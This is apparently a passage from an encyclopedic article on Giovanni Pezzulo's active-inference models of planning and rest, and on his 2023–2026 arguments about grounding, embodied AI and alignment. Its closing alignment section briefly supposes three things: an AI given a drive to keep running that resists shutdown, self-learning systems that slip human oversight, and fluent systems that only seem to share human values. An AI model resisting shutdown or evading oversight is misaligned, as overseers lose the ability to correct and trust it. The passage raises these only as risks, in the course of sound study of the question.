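In their first simulation, an agent must move a cursor up, left and left again through a small maze. The model has 60 neurons, four for each of five options (the four directions and staying put) at each of the three steps. When the goal appears, "up" competes with "down" for the first step while other moves compete for the later ones. The neurons for the winning moves then stay active together until the movement, as they do in monkeys. The first step settles fastest, although no rule in the model requires it.

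Donnarumma and colleagues reproduced results from three monkey studies in this way, and they say which parts they fitted. They chose the neurons' broad tuning to match the recordings. The monkeys initially leaned towards repeating a sequence in the order shown, so the researchers gave the model a prior belief in that order. The separate neurons for each step follow from the theory rather than from fitting.

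The paper also makes predictions that nobody had tested when it came out. In a task where three of six targets light up without repetition, before the third target appears, the activity representing it should fall for the two targets already seen and rise for the other four. Disrupting the brief sensory responses to the targets should make the animal infer the wrong sequence, if those responses are evidence for the plan and don't only store what the animal saw.

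### The brain at rest

All these models describe the brain during a task. The brain is also active at rest, and the structure of this activity resembles that of its activity during tasks. In *The secret life of predictive brains* (2021), Pezzulo, Marco Zorzi and Maurizio Corbetta proposed that resting activity is the generative model running with little input. In their account, the model keeps generating predictions with few errors to correct them, and the brain uses this time to prepare the model for later use.

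On this account, the brain prepares partly by simplifying its model. A model that keeps every detail of the day will predict the next day badly, so the brain removes unneeded details and keeps summaries of the most common situations, movements and bodily states. It also keeps a wide range of explanations available, because it may need any of them next. Stoianov, Maisto and Pezzulo (2022) modelled one version of this preparation in the hippocampus. Their model generates made-up journeys from what it has learned and trains on them, which helps it learn new routes without forgetting old ones.

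Dimakou, Pezzulo, Zangrossi and Corbetta extended the argument in *Neuron* in 2025, using evidence from different species and from scales ranging from groups of cells to whole-brain networks. It is well documented that brain activity at rest resembles activity during tasks, but there is a simpler explanation. Experience shapes the brain's connections, so any activity that flows through them will resemble task activity, whether or not it maintains anything. Stronger support would come from disturbing resting activity and finding that the brain's later predictions are worse in the way the theory implies.

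### Large problems and moving bodies

The maze models have few options, but four possible moves at each of ten steps already give 1,048,576 plans, too many for an agent to calculate expected free energy for each. *Active inference tree search in large POMDPs* (2025), by Maisto, Gregoretti, Friston and Pezzulo, adapts the search methods of game-playing programs to this problem. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent can't observe the whole situation.) The agent builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. It returns most often to branches with low expected free energy but still samples neglected ones, and it uses the results to choose its next move.

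They tried it on RockSample, a standard test in which a robot must decide which rocks are worth collecting, using a sensor that is less reliable at a distance. A seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks has 12,544 possible situations. The method performed about as well as the best existing planners, so active inference can handle problems of this size. The result doesn't show that people plan this way. In *Hierarchical Active Inference Using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) still describe scaling the approach to complex real-world problems as a challenge, and they propose their own hierarchy to address it.

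*Embodied decisions as active inference* (2025), by Priorelli, Stoianov and Pezzulo, returns to the lion and the gazelles. In this model, commitment comes from inference, whereas Lepora and Pezzulo had written it into their 2015 model by hand. The agent's belief about which target is right guides its movement, which it then treats as information about which target it is pursuing. Deciding and moving therefore overlap, and a change of mind becomes harder as the movement goes on.

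In simulations, this helped the agent act before an opportunity disappeared while keeping its accuracy high. Experiments had already shown the overlap and the penalty for changing one's mind, so the model's contribution is to explain both together. The arm-movement experiment that counted against commitment remains a problem for the new model too.

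## His views on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

In Pezzulo's models, an agent learns about its world partly by acting on it. In 2023 he began to apply this idea to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce new text or images. These systems learn patterns mostly from huge collections of things people have already written, drawn or filmed. Pezzulo argues that they therefore lack the kind of understanding that living things have. He is much less certain that this will limit what they can do.

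### The argument of "Generating meaning"

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this doubt in 1990, when he compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Such a system lacks grounding, the link between words or concepts and experience of the things they are about. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same reasoning to language models in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, though it has never seen anything the islanders write about. They concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however large it grows.

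Pezzulo came to the subject through active inference. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, had already used the theory to ask what a machine would need in order to explain its own decisions. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning*, then used it to compare generative AI with living organisms. The article appeared online in 2023 and in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. Besides Parr, Cisek and Friston, the co-authors included Andy Clark, a philosopher at the University of Sussex. Clark is known for arguing with David Chalmers, in 1998, that notebooks and other tools can be part of a person's mind, and he later became a leading advocate of predictive processing. Their argument has five steps:

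1. Brains and generative AI both rely on generative models.
2. An organism uses its model to stay alive, so the model must predict and help to control how the organism's own actions will change what it senses.
3. Each action also tests the model, because the world may not respond as predicted.
4. Learning in this way gives the organism a core understanding of the world and a sense that things matter, and its later knowledge builds on both.
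5. Generative AI learns passively, so it has no such foundation.

The article suggests that future systems could learn affordances by acting, either before passive training or instead of it.

In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, an article for *Time* magazine, Clark (2024) made the same case using his cat as an example. He usually sees the cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other. If he treads on the cat's tail, though, it will wail and may scratch him. By acting, he learns which regularities are causal. A system trained on text has only a "verbal fossil trail", the sentences people have written about what they did and what happened next. Clark compares it to someone who has the records of every past experiment but can't run a new one.

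An example with invented numbers shows what acting adds to observing. It rains on 30% of days. People carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Their shoes get wet on 80% of rainy days, with or without an umbrella, and never on dry days. Someone who records only umbrellas and shoes will find wet shoes on 64% of umbrella days and 4% of other days, and may conclude that umbrellas make shoes wet. If she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to carry an umbrella, she will find wet shoes on 24% of days with an umbrella and 24% of days without one, and see her mistake.

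Someone has to run an experiment, but anyone who reads the results can learn the same thing from them. People have written a lot about what happened when they tried things, so a system can learn about causes from text without causing anything itself. It can't test its own new guesses, which limits what it can discover more than what it can understand.

The claim about things mattering is separate. Clark's example is thirst. No amount of reading about it makes a computer need water.

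### The missing loop

In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov replied that the difference between language models and living things might not be fundamental. Jan Kulveit works in a research group at Charles University in Prague that studies alignment, or how to get AI systems to act in line with human goals and values. The three accepted active inference and argued that language models already fit most of it. In their account, training corresponds to perception because the model predicts text and corrects its errors, and since language reflects the world, it has to model some of the world too. Its output corresponds to action because people carry out plans that a chatbot wrote, other programs run on its answers, and its sentences reach web pages that may help to train its successors.

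They found that the models lacked a fast loop between action and perception. In 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and they mostly did not feed the effects of the previous model's actions back into training. A hotel guest feeling along the wall for a light switch needs to feel each touch immediately to know where to reach next.

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close the loop for commercial reasons, first by training models on earlier models' output, then by training them on conversations with users, and eventually by letting them learn continuously. They predicted that models would then become more agent-like and more aware of themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds can find herself on the screens by waving a hand.

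This is a good reply to the charge that models are passive, because it attributes their passivity to how developers trained and used them in 2023. It is less convincing about whether anything matters to a model. Kulveit and colleagues expect a closed loop to produce a drive to make the world match the model's predictions, which is how goals work in active inference. But a language model's predictions about text don't keep it alive, as an animal's predictions about food and water do.

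### Three routes for embodied AI

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, a commentary for the journal *EMBO Reports*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) describe three ways to develop robots and other AI that perceive and act in the physical world.

Developers could keep training systems on ever larger collections of text, video and recorded movement, an approach that works. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston accept that for many jobs, including some kinds of care work, it may not matter how a robot learned or whether it understands anything. But they worry that a system that learns only from human data can't go beyond what people know. *The Missing Reward* (2025) also cites studies projecting that demand for training data will soon exceed the public supply.

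Machines could instead learn by acting. The commentary cites David Silver and Richard Sutton, who argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience" in which it would no longer be limited by human data. One of its examples is a digital sports coach that learns which advice works by tracking athletes' performance. The coach has no body, so the benefit must come from acting and observing the result. For robots, this kind of learning is slow and expensive. The machines wear out, and current methods work poorly when there is noise or something unexpected happens.

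The third route is for machines to learn with people. A footballer learns to pass by playing with teammates who are ready to receive the ball, and people learn much of what they know about objects, rules and each other in a similar way. Machines that learn this way might lack some superhuman abilities, but Pezzulo and colleagues hope that people could work with them and trust them.

### Experience before language

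The commentary was rather loose about what "passive" means. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) define passive training as learning from data that others selected and curated, rather than data the learner gathered by acting. They think such training leaves out a grounded world model. A world model represents the hidden states of an environment and how actions change them. It is grounded if the learner acquired it through its own interaction with the world.

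Pezzulo and colleagues argue that current AI builds its knowledge of the world on language, instead of basing language on experience of the world as humans do. Their main example is the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", made to a robot. To respond well, the robot has to know where the cup is, whether it can reach it, and how to hold it without breaking it. It should also understand what the speaker wants and how people would feel if the cup broke. Many current robots run on systems that add vision and movement to a language model, so they start from what the model learned about words like "fragile", whereas a child has usually handled and dropped things before she learns the word.

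It isn't obvious why the order should matter if both learners end up connecting the word to the right objects and movements. People blind from birth learn a good deal about colour from conversation, so some human knowledge starts with language too. But they can relate it to plenty of other experience, whereas a language model starts with none.

The paper gives five examples of brain systems that support grounded world models. It presents them as a simplification, since each function involves large parts of the brain.

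| System | What it keeps track of | What else it may support |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Where the animal is and how movement changes this | Reasoning about abstract qualities as if they were places |
| Affordances | Which actions are open to this body now, and which could be soon | Imagining actions and working out other people's goals |
| Exploration | How much there is to learn from a situation | Switching between exploring and using what is already known |
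| Allostasis | What the body needs and will need | Emotion, motivation and judging outcomes as good or bad |
| Telling self from world | Which sensations the animal's own movements will cause | The sense of being in control of an action |

The best evidence for reuse comes from navigation. In rats, cells that respond to places in a maze can also respond to the pitch of a sound when the rat has to stop the sound at the right note. When people made inferences about fictional characters who differed in popularity and competence, their brain scans showed a pattern like the one grid cells produce during navigation. These findings suggest that the brain uses similar codes for physical and abstract spaces, but they don't show that a system has to learn about physical space before it can reason about abstract ones.

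Much of this machinery also seems to be in place before the animal explores anything. Some grid-cell activity appears in young animals before they navigate. In recordings from an immobilised worm, the activity of 109 neurons passed through patterns for moving forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues say that generative AI largely starts from a blank slate. They conclude that animals instead start with inherited circuits, which action then aligns with the world around them.

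That conclusion is plausible, but it weakens the contrast with AI. If evolution supplied much of the model, the individual animal did not learn that part by acting. A defender of passive training could say that initial training gives a language model what evolution gave the worm. Pezzulo could answer that the worm's ancestors had to act to survive, but that answer only requires that somebody acted at some point, and the people whose writing trains a language model did so too.

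### How passive are the agents of 2026?

A typical chatbot in 2023 answered a question and waited for the next one, whereas an AI agent in 2026 can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Developers also train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The agent's own attempts supply the data, so by Pezzulo's definition this part of the training isn't fully passive, though developers still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

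Pezzulo and colleagues reply that the interactive phase comes late and is usually much shorter than the passive phase before it, so language remains the foundation. This is a reasonable description, but it doesn't show a limit in principle. Developers can make the interactive phase longer or start it earlier, and even a short phase could greatly change a system's abilities.

AI agents now complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer days, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Neither achievement required a body, but both may have required action, because programming and mathematics let a system test its ideas by running code or checking a proof. These achievements therefore fit Pezzulo's view that learners benefit from testing their models, but they count against the idea that only a living body can provide the tests. They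 also show that a system trained on human data can go beyond what people already know, though this may be due to reinforcement learning.

Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that AI has concentrated on language partly because language suits the available computers. Text and code are easy to store and quick to check, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to deal with slippery handles and people who get in the way.

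They also concede that it is "unclear" whether passive training will run into fundamental limits. Passive and active learning may lead to similar representations of some things, such as space, and engineers may be able to ignore many biological details. Nobody yet knows which features of living things are essential to intelligence and which are accidents of evolution. These concessions are hard to reconcile with a confident reading of the 2023 article, which called testing by action essential to genuine understanding. The two positions are compatible only if a system can become extremely capable without genuinely understanding anything.

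### What understanding adds

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating thought as something a system either has or lacks. Cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary between people, so a model's failure at a task people can do doesn't show that it can't think. Evidence is also growing that language models generalise beyond their training data.

Pezzulo takes a graded view of intelligence. He works with Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, on forms of problem-solving that don't depend on a brain. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), they start from a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James, the ability to reach a fixed goal by varying means. One of their examples is a tadpole with an eye grafted onto its tail. The eye connects to the spinal cord and not directly to the brain, yet the tadpole can learn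 from what it sees.

Pezzulo and Levin compare systems partly by the size of their goals. A bacterium follows nearby sugar, while a person may work to stabilise food prices over the next century. By this standard, an AI agent that finds its own way to a proof has some intelligence. A further requirement is that intelligent systems set themselves new goals. The agent falls short of this to the extent that people still choose its problems.

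Whether anything can matter to a machine is harder to settle. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent could have a standard of its own if it acted to minimise expected free energy. It also considers the objection that such an agent might only be a model of an autonomous system, and that real autonomy might require a material body. Masi (2026) argues in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* that even a body may not be enough. On this view, a robot with a body and a good world model could use words competently, but they would probably mean nothing to it unless it was conscious.

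Another objection is to active inference, the theory behind Pezzulo's argument. *What active inference still can't do* disputes the claim that the theory explains how living things attend to what is relevant and ignore everything else. If the paper is right, active inference doesn't yet explain an ability that organisms have and AI may lack.

Pezzulo's claim about understanding can be tested only where understanding should improve performance. If passively trained robots kept breaking cups however much data they had, that would support his claim. If they learned to handle cups as carefully as people do, the remaining disagreement would mostly be about what the word "understanding" means.

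### Human values

Pezzulo's views on alignment follow from his account of grounding. According to the 2026 paper, people's concern for others and respect for ethical limits depend on the systems that sense the body's condition and produce emotion, because these support empathy and attachment. Pezzulo and colleagues ask whether developers can add such capacities to AI late in its development or must build them in from the start. They suggest that AI trained through continuous interaction with people might come to share human values more naturally.

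This is a conjecture, and neither paper tests it. The 2025 commentary calls learning through social interaction "largely unexplored" and says we don't yet know whether it is feasible and effective. One test would be to train two otherwise similar systems, one with social interaction from the start and the other with the usual late feedback, and compare how they behave in situations new to both.

The proposal contains some tension, because if human care depends on bodily emotion, a machine without anything similar might learn from people what they value without caring about it. Confidence tricksters also grow up among other people and understand them very well, yet they exploit them. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest giving future AI mechanisms analogous to the human ones, which might help. But if those mechanisms included a need to keep itself running, the machine would have a reason to resist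 being switched off.

In the commentary, Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that systems that learn by themselves give people fewer opportunities for oversight and may pursue their goals in ways that nobody can follow. Fluent conversation can also make a system seem to share human values when it doesn't. The researchers therefore want developers to consider alignment early in the design process.

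Pezzulo does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk or regulation outside his papers. The notes for his podcast interview with Paul Verschure, *Giovanni Pezzulo on predictive brain and embodied cognition*, are about prediction, mental simulation and how expert climbers study an unfamiliar wall.
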